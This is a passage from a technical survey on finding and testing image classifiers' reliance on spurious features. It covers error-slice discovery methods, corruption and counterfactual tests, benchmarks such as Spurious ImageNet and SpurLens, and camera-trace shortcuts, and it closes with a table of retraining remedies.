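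The made-up Waterbirds model from the first section shows why this can work. It misclassifies 20% of landbirds on water and 1% of landbirds on land. If a validation set has equal numbers of both, about 95% of the landbirds that the model classifies as waterbirds are on water, so anyone looking through these errors will see water in nearly every picture. If 95% of the landbirds are on land, as in the training set, only about half of these errors are on water. Sorting errors by true and predicted class is worth doing before running any clustering algorithm, preferably on data where the suspected correlation is weak.

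Eyuboglu and colleagues also compared embeddings and found that, for real trained networks, CLIP's were no better than those of BiT, a network trained on images alone. Both beat the audited network's own activations by nearly 15 points of precision, but CLIP's lead over those activations was much smaller on correlation slices. Their explanation is that a network that relies on a feature is likely to represent it. The audited network's own activations are therefore a reasonable choice when a spurious feature is suspected.

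On this kind of benchmark, a method's score doesn't improve when it finds real faults outside the known slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues partly control for this by using simulated models whose errors outside those slices are random.

### Spotlight, GEORGE and compactness

GEORGE (2020) reduces the audited model's activations to two dimensions and clusters each class separately. Spotlight (2022) searches for a region where images lie close together and the model's loss is high. Neither method describes the groups it finds, so a person has to look at the images.

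*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* turns "these images belong together" into a quantity that an algorithm can maximise. Its method, MCSD, links every image to its $k$ nearest neighbours in an embedding, with $q_{ij}=1$ if image $j$ is one of the neighbours of image $i$ and 0 otherwise. The compactness of a slice $S$ is

$$\mathrm{MC}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S}q_{ij},$$

the average number of an image's neighbours that are also in the slice. MCSD then gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

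$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jq_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on image $i$ and $\alpha$ is the largest share of the $n$ images that the slice may contain. The images with the highest weights form the slice. To find another, the auditor removes these images and runs the method again.

Suppose $\lambda=0.5$. An image that the model classifies correctly, with a loss of 0.1 and eight links to the slice, adds $0.1+0.5\times8=4.1$ to the objective. An isolated error with a loss of 3 adds only 3. MCSD therefore selects a typical member of the group over an unusual image that the model gets badly wrong, and some images in the slice may not be errors. Since MCSD needs only a loss for each image, it also works for models other than classifiers, such as object detectors.

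On dcbench, MCSD had the highest precision at 10 for all three types of slice. The comparison includes PlaneSpot, which also clusters embeddings while taking errors into account:

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

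Even so, on correlation slices, fewer than half of MCSD's top images were correct, and the table leaves out the confusion-matrix baseline that beat Domino.

Compactness can also serve as a score when nobody knows the true slices. On CelebA, it always rose as slices became more specific, such as from all blond people to blond men, whereas embedding variance did not always fall. It is less suitable for comparing methods, because it favours MCSD, which maximises it. Higher compactness also does not always mean higher precision. On correlation slices, Spotlight's results were more compact than Domino's but less precise.

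### CB-SLICE and the model's own concepts

Domino's phrases come from CLIP, so they can describe a group of images correctly without explaining why the audited model got them wrong. *CB-SLICE* avoids this by working inside a concept bottleneck. It has three steps:

1. **Find error-prone concepts.** For each misclassified validation image, set each concept to absent and then to present, and measure how much the class probabilities change. Keep the ten concepts per class with the highest average score.
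2. **Cluster the errors.** Fit a mixture model to the network's scores for these concepts. Two extra loss terms encourage images in a cluster to share both their true concepts and their predicted ones, so one cluster might contain small birds that the model takes for medium-sized.
3. **Explain each cluster.** Report the concepts that, if changed, would most affect which cluster an image belongs to, and say whether the model predicted them correctly.

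The score in the first step is

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\Vert\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\Vert\,\hat y),$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability that concept $i$ is present, $\hat y$ is the original class prediction, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to a small bird being medium-sized and treats the concept as present. The second term is then zero. If changing the concept to absent lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 90% to 30%, the divergence is 1.03 and the score is 0.10. If the concept's probability were 99%, the same correction would still fix the mistake, but the score would be only 0.01. The filter can therefore miss concepts that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

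The paper compares methods on four datasets. Two are Waterbirds and CelebA. MetaShift contains cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors, and MNIST-Sum asks for the sum of two handwritten digits. K-means is ordinary clustering that ignores errors. HiBug2 goes through all combinations of up to three attributes and keeps those where accuracy is below average. The table gives precision at 10 on a bottleneck that learned the concepts first and the classes afterwards:

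| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| K-means | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The gap between CB-SLICE and Domino widens if we count the whole slice instead of the top ten images. On Waterbirds, 70% of the images in CB-SLICE's matching slices came from the known groups, compared with 17% for Domino.

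However, part of this advantage is unrelated to concepts. CB-SLICE clusters only errors, and the paper suggests that this explains much of its precision. Based on the published accuracies, this model makes about 31 errors on landbirds, 28 of them on water, and about 84 errors on waterbirds, 23 of them on land. Sorting the errors by true label would therefore give two groups with 91% and 27% of their errors on the mismatched background. The average, 59%, is much closer to CB-SLICE's precision than to Domino's.

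CB-SLICE used ten clusters on Waterbirds, while Domino used four. Precision at 10 counts only the best-matching cluster, so the extra clusters gave CB-SLICE more chances to find a good match. HiBug2 had to search all classes together rather than one at a time, which made it harder to separate landbirds on water from waterbirds on water.

CB-SLICE's explanations are more detailed than Domino's, but they can miss the underlying cause of an error. In one slice of landbirds that the model classified as waterbirds, CB-SLICE found that the model had wrongly predicted "medium size". This mistake makes the wrong class likely because about 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. The water in the background probably causes some of the mistakes about size, in which case "medium size" is only the last step in the error. The model classifies more than 99% of landbirds on land correctly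 but only about 80% of landbirds on water, and the backgrounds were pasted in. The paper argues from the 80% figure that the background alone can't explain the errors.

CB-SLICE also has the drawbacks of any concept bottleneck. The Waterbirds model needed labels for 112 bird attributes and four backgrounds. For MetaShift, CLIP assigned the concept labels, so CLIP's mistakes could still affect the explanations. A bottleneck trained as a substitute for an ordinary network may also fail differently from that network. On images of waterbirds on land, the ordinary network was 75.0% accurate, while the bottleneck in the table was 47.7% accurate.

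### Clustering heatmaps

Photographs that look quite different can have similar heatmaps if the model uses the same part of each. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in their study of the horse tag, groups images on this basis:

1. Compute a heatmap for each image.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a low resolution.
3. Cluster them, so that heatmaps with similar patterns end up together.
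4. Inspect the images in each cluster and decide whether the highlighted region belongs to the object.

This clustering is suited to finding a tag that is always in the same corner, but a watermark that moves around may be spread over several clusters. The clusters could also serve as group labels for retraining, if they are accurate enough.

With SpRAy, a person has to decide which patterns are shortcuts. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) automates part of that decision by comparing three models. The first is the model being audited. The second was trained to predict the same label, but on data in which the suspected attribute, such as the background, is roughly balanced. The third was trained on the same balanced data to predict the attribute itself.

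For each image, they divide the three heatmaps into a grid and rank the cells by importance. They then use linear regression to remove whatever the balanced model's ranking explains from the other two rankings. If what remains of the audited model's ranking correlates with what remains of the attribute model's, the audited model is looking where the attribute is. The contribution of cell $i$ is

$$c_i=z_{1,i}\,z_{2,i},$$

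where $z_{1,i}$ and $z_{2,i}$ are the standardised remainders. Cells with positive contributions form a shortcut map. Swapping the roles of the balanced model and the attribute model gives a task map, which shows where the audited model agrees with the balanced one. A factorisation algorithm then sums up all the maps in eight recurring patterns, the "shortcut groups".

A positive contribution doesn't always mean that a cell is important. If both models rank a cell lower than expected, its contribution is the product of two negative numbers, which is positive. Achara and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading the maps as causal evidence.

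To test whether the groups help locate errors, they fitted the groups and estimated each group's error rate on half of a balanced test set, then used the results to rank the images in the other half by risk. For a ResNet on Waterbirds, the riskiest 20% of images contained 73.8% of the errors, compared with the 20% expected from a random selection. On CelebA, the figure was 59.3%. The lowest among ten combinations of dataset and model was 31.5%, on photographs of skin lesions.

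A simpler score ranks images by how little the audited model's heatmap agrees with the balanced model's. It did even better in nine of the ten cases, so the groups are more useful for seeing what kinds of patterns exist than for finding errors. For the ResNet on Waterbirds, this score found 79.5% of the errors. Ranking by agreement with the attribute model found only 36.7%, perhaps because the background in a balanced set leads to the right answer as often as to the wrong one.

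Achara and colleagues also covered 32 of the 256 cells in each image and measured how this changed accuracy and the gap between the best and worst groups. The changes below are for Waterbirds, in percentage points. A vision transformer (ViT) is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Covered cells | ResNet accuracy | ResNet gap | ViT accuracy | ViT gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
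| Shortcut regions | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Task regions | −26.5 | +58.8 | −18.5 | +40.3 |
| Random regions | −8.7 | +35.1 | −2.6 | +12.3 |

This is good evidence that the task maps show where the bird is, but much weaker evidence for the shortcut maps. The gap should have shrunk if covering the shortcut regions removed the misleading cue, but it grew slightly. An eighth of the image may be too small an area to hide a background. Achara and colleagues got better results by changing the network's internal activations. Weakening the shortcut regions and strengthening the task regions this way shrank the gap by 5.4 points for the ResNet and 9.7 for the ViT.

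The method requires someone to suspect an attribute and label enough images to train the other two models, so it can't discover unknown attributes. Achara and colleagues suggest using slice discovery first to find candidate attributes.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Singla and colleagues had 14 practitioners explain errors, but nobody checked whether the explanations were right. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) did check people's explanations. They trained a model to detect everyday objects in photographs and showed 15 people 20 images at a time. The images came from slices found by Domino or PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the model's errors. For each set, participants wrote down a kind of image on which they thought the model did badly, producing 180 hypotheses.

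To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to search for images that fit it and checked them by hand, keeping up to 40. They compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 images of the same class. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy on the matching images was lower by more than a set margin, such as 20 points. With samples of this size, the measured difference has a standard error of roughly 9 points, so some hypotheses will be misjudged.

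Participants were more likely to form correct hypotheses from Domino's and PlaneSpot's slices than from random errors. But they also formed incorrect ones, and different people often described the same slice differently. The number of images that fitted a hypothesis was not significantly associated with whether it was correct. The study was too small to rule out a weak association, but this result casts doubt on the common practice of judging slices by how much their images have in common.

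Suppose that 18 of the 20 aeroplanes a model misses are in front of a blue sky. "Aeroplanes against a blue sky" describes this slice well, but it is a poor explanation for the errors if 90% of the aeroplanes the model detects also have a blue sky. A slice made up mostly of errors can't reveal this, because it leaves out most of the successes.

Johnson and colleagues point out that acting on a wrong hypothesis can do harm. If a company collects more photographs of stop signs in snow when snow isn't the problem, it wastes effort and may make the model worse on other images.

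### When to cluster

Correlating errors with individual features is the better starting point when a good feature list exists. It produces a rule with a cut-off that someone can test on new images, and the shuffling test gives it a p-value. Clustering is worth trying if the best rules leave most of the errors unexplained, or if the misclassified images seem to share something that no single feature captures. But it needs a fair number of errors. A class with 50 validation images and a 30% error rate has only 15 errors, so four clusters would average about four images each.

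When an algorithm uses the model's errors to form a cluster, the cluster's high error rate is not evidence of a fault. As with a rule from a decision tree, the auditor has to confirm the finding on images that were not used in the search. The auditor writes down what the cluster's images seem to share, collects new images that fit the description whether or not the model classifies them correctly, and compares their error rate with that of the rest of the class. If the error rate is higher on the new images too, the description becomes a named feature, and the auditor can test whether the model depends on it.

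## Testing whether a model depends on a feature, and how much

A feature that correlates with a model's errors may not be their cause. Purses without a visible buckle may also be smaller, darker or more often mislabelled than other purses, and any of these could explain why a model misses them.

A model depends on a feature if changing the feature, and nothing else, changes its predictions. Nobody can change exactly one thing in a photograph, so researchers use four approximations. From the weakest evidence to the strongest, they are:

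| Test | What a clear result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare natural images with and without the feature | The model does worse on real images that lack the feature | Whether another difference between the two sets is the cause |
| Corrupt the region with the feature, or the region with the object | The model uses something in that region | Whether it reacts to the lost content or to the corruption |
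| Add or remove the feature | Predictions change when the feature does | Whether the edit left traces of its own |
| Show the feature without the object | The feature alone is enough for the prediction | Whether the model needs the feature when the object is there |

The order is only a rough guide, because the tests measure different things. A model may recognise every hummingbird without relying on a bird feeder and still label an empty feeder as a hummingbird. The last test would detect this problem, but the first would not.

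### Comparing natural images

The simplest test uses pictures that already exist. Wang and colleagues sort the images of each class by spuriosity, a score for how strongly the spurious features of the class are present. If $\mathcal{S}(c)$ is the set of neural features that people have judged spurious for class $c$, the spuriosity of image $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Spuriosity}_c(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}(c)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{S}(c)}\frac{r_j(x)-\mu_{jc}}{\sigma_{jc}},$$

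where $r_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$ in a robust network, and $\mu_{jc}$ and $\sigma_{jc}$ are its mean and standard deviation over the images of the class. Dividing by the standard deviation stops features with large activations from dominating the score.

Suppose "otter" has two spurious features, water (mean 1.2, standard deviation 0.5) and rocks (mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.4). A picture of an otter in a river has activations of 2.2 for water and 0.4 for rocks. The first is 2 standard deviations above its mean and the second is 1 below, so the image's spuriosity is their average, $(2-1)/2=0.5$. An otter on a lawn, with activations of 0.2 and 0.4, scores $(-2-1)/2=-1.5$. Because of the averaging, a high water activation can offset a low rock activation. An auditor who suspects only the water feature should therefore rank the images by that feature alone.

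The spurious gap is a model's accuracy on the images with the highest spuriosity minus its accuracy on those with the lowest. Wang and colleagues computed it for 89 networks on the 357 ImageNet classes with at least one known spurious feature, using the top 10 and bottom 10 of each class's 50 validation images. Every network's accuracy, averaged over the classes, was roughly 10 to 30 points lower on the low-spuriosity images.

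The gaps varied more between classes than between networks, with 3.1 times the variance. Networks also tended to have large gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of networks. Wang and colleagues conclude that a network's biases depend far more on its training data than on the training method.

That is plausible, but the figure of 3.1 probably overstates the case. Each network's average gap rests on 7,140 images, while each class's gap rests on only 20, which are the same for every network. At an accuracy of 80%, the gap between two sets of ten images has a standard error of about 18 points. If the bottom ten happen to include some blurred pictures, most networks will do badly on them. This raises the variance across classes and the correlation between networks, whether or not spurious features play a role. Nearly all the networks were also trained on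 ImageNet, so the comparison did not vary the training data.

Some networks did better on low-spuriosity images than their accuracy on high-spuriosity images would predict. The clearest case was zero-shot CLIP, which picks the class name whose text embedding best matches the picture and isn't trained on ImageNet's labels. Its advantage shrank a lot after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Adversarially trained ResNets did the worst relative to that prediction. They rely on spurious features more than most networks do, which makes them a reasonable tool for finding those features.

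### When the spurious feature lowers accuracy

The average gap was negative in 15.7% of the classes (about 56), meaning networks did worse when the spurious features were present. In the most striking example, "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the high-spuriosity images.

The spurious feature here, the metallic body of a car, occurs with car wheels but is also a core feature of several car classes. A feature helps a class only if its weight in the class score formula is larger for that class than for the rival class. If the car body adds 2 to the score for "car wheel" and 5 to the score for "sports car", it makes "car wheel" less likely to win, even though its weight for "car wheel" is positive. Wang and colleagues call this a spurious feature collision. Many collisions are possible, because 63.8% of the spurious features they studied are core features of some other class.

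Many of these errors are arguably sensible answers, such as "sports car" for a picture of a whole car labelled "car wheel". ImageNet gives each picture one label, but a later relabelling project found several objects in 14% of the validation images. For the five classes with the most negative gaps, the share was 80% among high-spuriosity images and 8% among low-spuriosity ones.

An auditor should look at the gap for each class as well as the average, because positive and negative gaps cancel out in the average. A negative gap often means that the model treats the feature as evidence for something else, or that the labels need checking. It doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature.

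Positive gaps need checking too, because high- and low-spuriosity images can differ in other ways. For example, otters on land might be farther from the camera than otters in water. Such differences can also shrink the gap. Wang and colleagues observe that lighters are easier to see in pictures without a flame, which would make the gap understate the model's dependence on flames.

### Corrupting part of the image

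Altering the same picture avoids comparing different otters. Singla and Feizi add random noise to the region that activates a neural feature:

$$x' = x+\sigma\,(z\odot m).$$

Here $m$ is a mask made from the feature's heatmap, with values from 0 to 1, $z$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. At $\sigma=0.25$, a person can still recognise what is in the picture, so ideally a model's prediction wouldn't change.

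An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the unaltered images in the "drake" (male duck) class. Adding noise to any one spurious feature, such as the water, reduced accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to any one core feature, such as the bird's head, reduced it by at most 4.6 points.

Singla and Feizi found a similar pattern in 34 of the 93 classes with a known spurious feature. In these classes, corrupting some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than corrupting some core feature. This criterion is lenient because it allows comparing the spurious feature whose corruption lowers accuracy most with the core feature whose corruption lowers it least. A network could meet it even if it relied mainly on a duck's head, a little on the water and not at all on the tail.

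They also measured accuracy with noise on the spurious regions ("core accuracy") and with noise on the core regions ("spurious accuracy"). In four ordinary networks, noise on either kind of region lowered accuracy by a similar amount. But classes with equal accuracy on clean images could differ a lot once noise was added. With very strong noise ($\sigma=2$) on the spurious regions, one network still recognised about 40% of triumphal arches but almost no ostriches, although it had classified every clean image of both correctly.

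A network that tolerates noise well will have a high score on both measures, whatever features it uses. When Singla and colleagues extended the test to 42 networks and all 1,000 classes, they introduced a measure called relative core sensitivity to correct for this:

$$\mathrm{RCS}=\frac{a_C-a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{a_C+a_S}{2},$$

where $a_C$ is core accuracy and $a_S$ is spurious accuracy. The denominator is the largest gap possible for a given average. A network with 80% core accuracy and 40% spurious accuracy has an RCS of $0.4/0.8=0.5$. One with 95% and 85% has a much smaller gap but the same RCS, since $0.1/0.2=0.5$.

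Convolutional networks had an average RCS of 0.41 and transformers 0.23, where a higher value means that a network relies more on core regions. Adversarial training lowered the RCS of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differed by only 0.37 points in accuracy on clean images but by 9.23 points in core accuracy.

### The objection to corrupted images

Singla and Feizi chose noise instead of blacking out the region because ImageNet's training pictures don't have black patches. If accuracy drops on a picture with a black patch, the cause may be the missing feature or just the strangeness of the picture. But training pictures rarely have patches of noise either. Wang and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the noise tests, later listed the problems:

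- A model's behaviour on unnatural images may not reflect its behaviour on real images that lack the feature.
- The results are sensitive to the strength of the noise.
- Networks tolerate noise to different degrees, partly because some of them had noisy images in their training, so their drops in accuracy aren't comparable.

These problems matter for CLIP in particular. In the noise test, zero-shot CLIP transformers had the lowest RCS of all the networks, but in the comparison of natural images, zero-shot CLIP was the most robust. RCS corrects for a network's average tolerance of noise but not for how noise in one region disrupts its processing of another. The natural images are probably better evidence of how a model behaves on real photographs.

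Corruption tests are more convincing when they compare regions or kinds of damage within one network. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues removed one kind of information from a region at a time, by turning it grey to remove colour, blurring it to remove texture, or rotating small patches of it to break up shape. Removing colour from a European green lizard's body made it much harder to recognise, while shape mattered most for books in a bookcase. In one picture, blurring a keyboard and desk improved the prediction. Across all 5,000 class-feature pairs, the effects on a ResNet-50 and a small transformer had a correlation of 0.72, so the two networks used much the same information despite their different designs.

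### Adding or removing the feature

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the horse tag by cutting it out and by pasting it onto a Ferrari. Removing a feature shows whether the model needs it, and adding it shows whether the feature can change the answer. When a model has several sources of evidence, its answer may not change if one is removed, as Sharma found with his aeroplane features, so an auditor should try both edits where possible.

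Waterbirds uses the same principle on a larger scale. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. It recognised 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. Differences between the birds are unlikely to explain these gaps, because the dataset's makers chose the backgrounds. But the birds look pasted onto them, so a real gull on a real field might be easier or harder to recognise.

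Any edit can leave traces. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that a mask cut exactly around an object still reveals its shape, while a rectangle that hides the shape may also hide much of the rest of the picture. As a control, an auditor could cover the buckle in one copy of each purse picture and an equally large patch of plain leather in another.

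For example, say that a model recognises 100 purses, misses 30 of them when the buckle is covered and misses 8 when the leather is covered. If 4 purses are in both groups, then 26 fail only without the buckle and 4 fail only without the patch of leather. If the buckle were no more important than the leather, the two numbers should be about equal. The difference between them is

$$z=\frac{26-4}{\sqrt{26+4}}\approx 4.0$$

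standard errors, which is strong evidence that the buckle matters for these pictures. (The numbers are invented.) The test can't say how many purses in the model's real work lack a buckle, so the auditor has to estimate separately how much the dependence costs.

### Showing the feature without the object

A spurious feature does the most harm when it can produce the prediction by itself. Neuhaus and colleagues call such features harmful and describe two ways they arise. A classifier may apply a class too broadly, as when it calls bird feeders hummingbirds. Or two classes may share a feature that is more common in one of them. Fireboats and fountains both have jets of water, but jets are more common in the fireboat pictures, so the classifier calls many fountains fireboats.

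To find candidates, they used combinations of a robust network's neural features rather than single ones. For class $k$, each neural feature $j$ adds $w_{kj}r_j(x)$ to the class score. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these contributions vary most among the training images of the class, and the score becomes

$$s_k(x)=\text{constant}+\sum_l \alpha_l(x),$$

where $\alpha_l(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$. Different components tend to pick out different subsets of the images, while the most important single features often pick out nearly the same ones. For "hummingbird", one component responded to red feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training pictures. The five single features that Singla and Feizi's method selects for this class did not include one for feeders.

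People then looked at ten components per class, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and marked 322 of them as spurious, in 230 classes. For 100 of these features, Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set called Spurious ImageNet:

1. Sort the photographs in OpenImages, a collection of 9 million, by $\alpha_l(x)$.
2. Keep those that, according to two people, show the spurious feature but not the object.
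3. Keep only those that at least two of four chosen classifiers assign to the wrong class, such as "hummingbird" for a picture of a feeder.
4. Collect 75 photographs per feature, or 7,500 in all.

A model's score for a class is its AUC (or AUROC), which is how often it gives the class a higher probability on a random test image of the real object than on a random image of the spurious feature. Random guessing would score 0.5.

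The robust network averaged 0.630 over the 100 classes. Among the ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the best in the main comparison reached 0.882. Results for the same architecture with different training data are more informative. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection that has classes of its own for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus:

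| Architecture | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

This is more direct evidence for Wang and colleagues' claim about training data than their own comparison of classes, although ImageNet-21k also differs in size. The improvement was uneven, and classes such as "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected. Networks pretrained on even larger collections did no better. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 0.912.

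Spurious ImageNet proves that the problem exists in real, unedited photographs, but it can't show how common the problem is. The third step keeps only pictures that already fooled two classifiers, so a model's result on them is weak evidence of how it handles feeders in general. The step also disadvantages the four chosen classifiers, and probably similar ones, in any ranking.

A high AUC can be misleading as well, because AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If a model gives every hummingbird a probability of 0.99 and every empty feeder 0.90, its AUC is a perfect 1, yet it classifies every empty feeder as a hummingbird. An auditor should also report how often the model predicts the wrong class.

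Another difficulty is that the classifier must output one of 1,000 labels even when none is correct. ImageNet has no class for bird feeders, so every label is wrong for a photograph of only a feeder, and "hummingbird" may be the best guess. Errors are more serious when a correct label exists. Some of the feeder photographs show bees, and "bee" is an ImageNet class, but the classifiers still labeled them "hummingbird".

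### CLIP and the background

CLIP did well on ImageNet's low-spuriosity images. *From What to How* (2025) also found it more robust to spurious features than linear classifiers, in a test that included 50 of the features from Neuhaus and colleagues. CLIP did much worse when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the picture contained text.

But spurious features found in ImageNet may not be the ones that matter most for CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the web. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) mention in *Invisible Shortcuts* that pictures of cardboard boxes often have watermarks in LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. A test for CLIP should cover correlations of this kind.

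*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* tried to test whether CLIP models depend on the background using CounterAnimal, a set of real animal photographs divided into a "common" part with usual backgrounds and a "counter" part with unusual ones. CLIP models do worse on the counter part, which suggests that they depend on the background, but two later papers dispute this interpretation.

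*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) compared the gap between the two parts before and after masking out the background. All the CLIP models had gaps of more than 5 points on the original pictures. Masking made almost no difference for two large models with gaps of about 10 and 6 points. It should have closed most of the gap if the background were the main cause. The paper concludes that reliance on the background can't be the only explanation for these models' gaps.

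*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masked groups of related pixels to see which ones CLIP's predictions depended on. It attributes the lower accuracy to differences in viewpoint and size and to confusion between similar animals. It also introduced COVAR, a benchmark that varies these factors for each kind of object, and tested 18 versions of CLIP on it.

The dispute shows why comparing natural images is the weakest of the four tests. An animal in an unusual place may also be farther away or facing another direction. The Waterbirds result shows that CLIP uses backgrounds to some extent, but CounterAnimal probably overstates how much.

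### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model takes pictures and text and answers in text, so an auditor can ask it directly whether an object is present. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, used this to test for spurious features without human annotators:

1. GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear with an object, such as a road for "fire hydrant", and filters out those that are part of the object or hard to detect.
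2. An object detector scores every image for each remaining feature.
3. The model under test answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about the object, on the images with the highest scores and those with the lowest.
4. The feature with the largest difference in "yes" answers becomes the reported spurious feature.

On images that contain the object, the difference is a spurious gap in recognition. On images without the object, it measures how much the feature increases false detections. Like Spurious ImageNet, the second measurement uses images that show the feature without the object, but it doesn't start from images that had already fooled a classifier.

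Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places, such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects when the spurious feature was present and 67.6% when it was absent. The feature also made the model report absent objects 26 times as often.

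The last step of the method exaggerates these figures somewhat, because the largest of many differences is partly due to chance. With 50 images on each side and 80% accuracy, a single difference has a standard error of 8 points. If 20 features had no effect, the largest difference among them would still average about 15 points. However, Hosseini and colleagues found their gaps significant compared with a random baseline, and the gaps remained stable with more images. In 93% of the sampled COCO images, people also agreed with the detector on whether the feature was present. The dependence is therefore very likely real, though its exact size is uncertain.

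The dependence also seems hard to remove through prompting. Telling the models about the spurious features didn't help meaningfully, and asking them to reason first helped only slightly in some cases. In another experiment, the researchers deleted the parts of the model's input that represented the object, and the models still often reported seeing it. The vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, showed similar biases by itself, so the language part isn't the only source.

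Only one of the five models tested, Qwen-3.5-9B, dates from 2026, and it is small. The study shows that training on language doesn't remove dependence on spurious features, but it doesn't measure how strong that dependence is in the largest current models.

### Traces of the camera

Some spurious features are invisible. Cameras and the software that saves their pictures leave faint patterns in the pixels, and those patterns can help predict the label if photographers use different equipment for different subjects.

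Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, first checked whether 47 vision encoders record such patterns. They trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output to predict how a picture had been processed or which camera took it. With encoders trained on captioned images, such as CLIP, the classifier could identify which of six levels of JPEG compression had been used with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. For the test on camera manufacturers, the researchers hid the central 95% of each picture so that its subject couldn't reveal the answer. Accuracy exceeded 20% with every encoder trained on captioned images, and 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine manufacturers.

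This shows that the information is there, but not that predictions depend on it. To test dependence, the researchers classified each picture by its nearest neighbours among the training images and changed only the compression. In one condition, the test picture had the same compression as the training images of its own class, and the other classes had a different one. In the other condition, it shared its compression with the wrong classes instead. Stojnić and colleagues use the difference in accuracy as their measure:

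$$\Delta=\left|A_{\text{own class same}}-A_{\text{other classes same}}\right|.$$

An encoder that was unaffected by compression would have a $\Delta$ of zero. Changing an image's compression is about as close as a test can get to changing only one feature, since the subject, pose and background stay the same.

To find the cause, Stojnić and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on copies of ImageNet with a planted correlation. They gave each class one of 22 compression settings and varied the share of its images that used that setting, with random settings for the rest. $\Delta$ rose with this share. At high shares, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images with the same link between class and compression, as expected if the networks used compression as a shortcut. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and camera type, although the researchers had not planted those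 correlations.

The same happened with natural correlations. In LAION, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each, with a weaker than usual, typical or stronger than usual link between subject and camera settings. Networks trained on the subset with the strongest link were the most easily misled by camera settings and the worst at recognising what was in the picture.

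Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive to these traces than networks trained on ordinary ImageNet, where labels and compression are less closely linked. But in Neuhaus and colleagues' test, the same pretraining reduced dependence on visible features such as bird feeders. A larger dataset can evidently weaken one spurious correlation and strengthen another, so a good result for one feature is weak evidence about other features.

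Heatmaps and annotators are unlikely to reveal a compression trace, but testing for one is easy. An auditor can save each test image at several quality levels and count how often the model's prediction changes. If one class in the training data came mostly from a single source, such as one camera or one website, the auditor should run this test even if nothing on the list of visible features looks wrong.

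## Retraining to reduce the dependence

Once tests have shown that a model depends on a spurious feature, engineers can retrain all or part of it. The methods open to them depend on what the audit has produced:

| What the audit has produced | Possible repairs | What the repair changes |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels | Adding or discarding images, Group DRO, last-layer retraining | How much each group counts in training |
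| Only a list of errors or a ranking | Just Train Twice, tuning on low-spuriosity images, choosing a subset by difficulty | How much the images that seem to contradict the shortcut count |
| The feature's location in each image | Heatmap penalties, Core Risk Minimization | Which pixels the model can use |
| The feature's direction in the network's activations | The ClArC methods, SpuFix | What reaches the later layers or the class score |
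| A way to edit images, and a teacher to judge the edits | Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | Which images are in the training set |

Most of these repairs suit spurious features better than overemphasised ones, which a model should still use to some extent.

### Adding or discarding images

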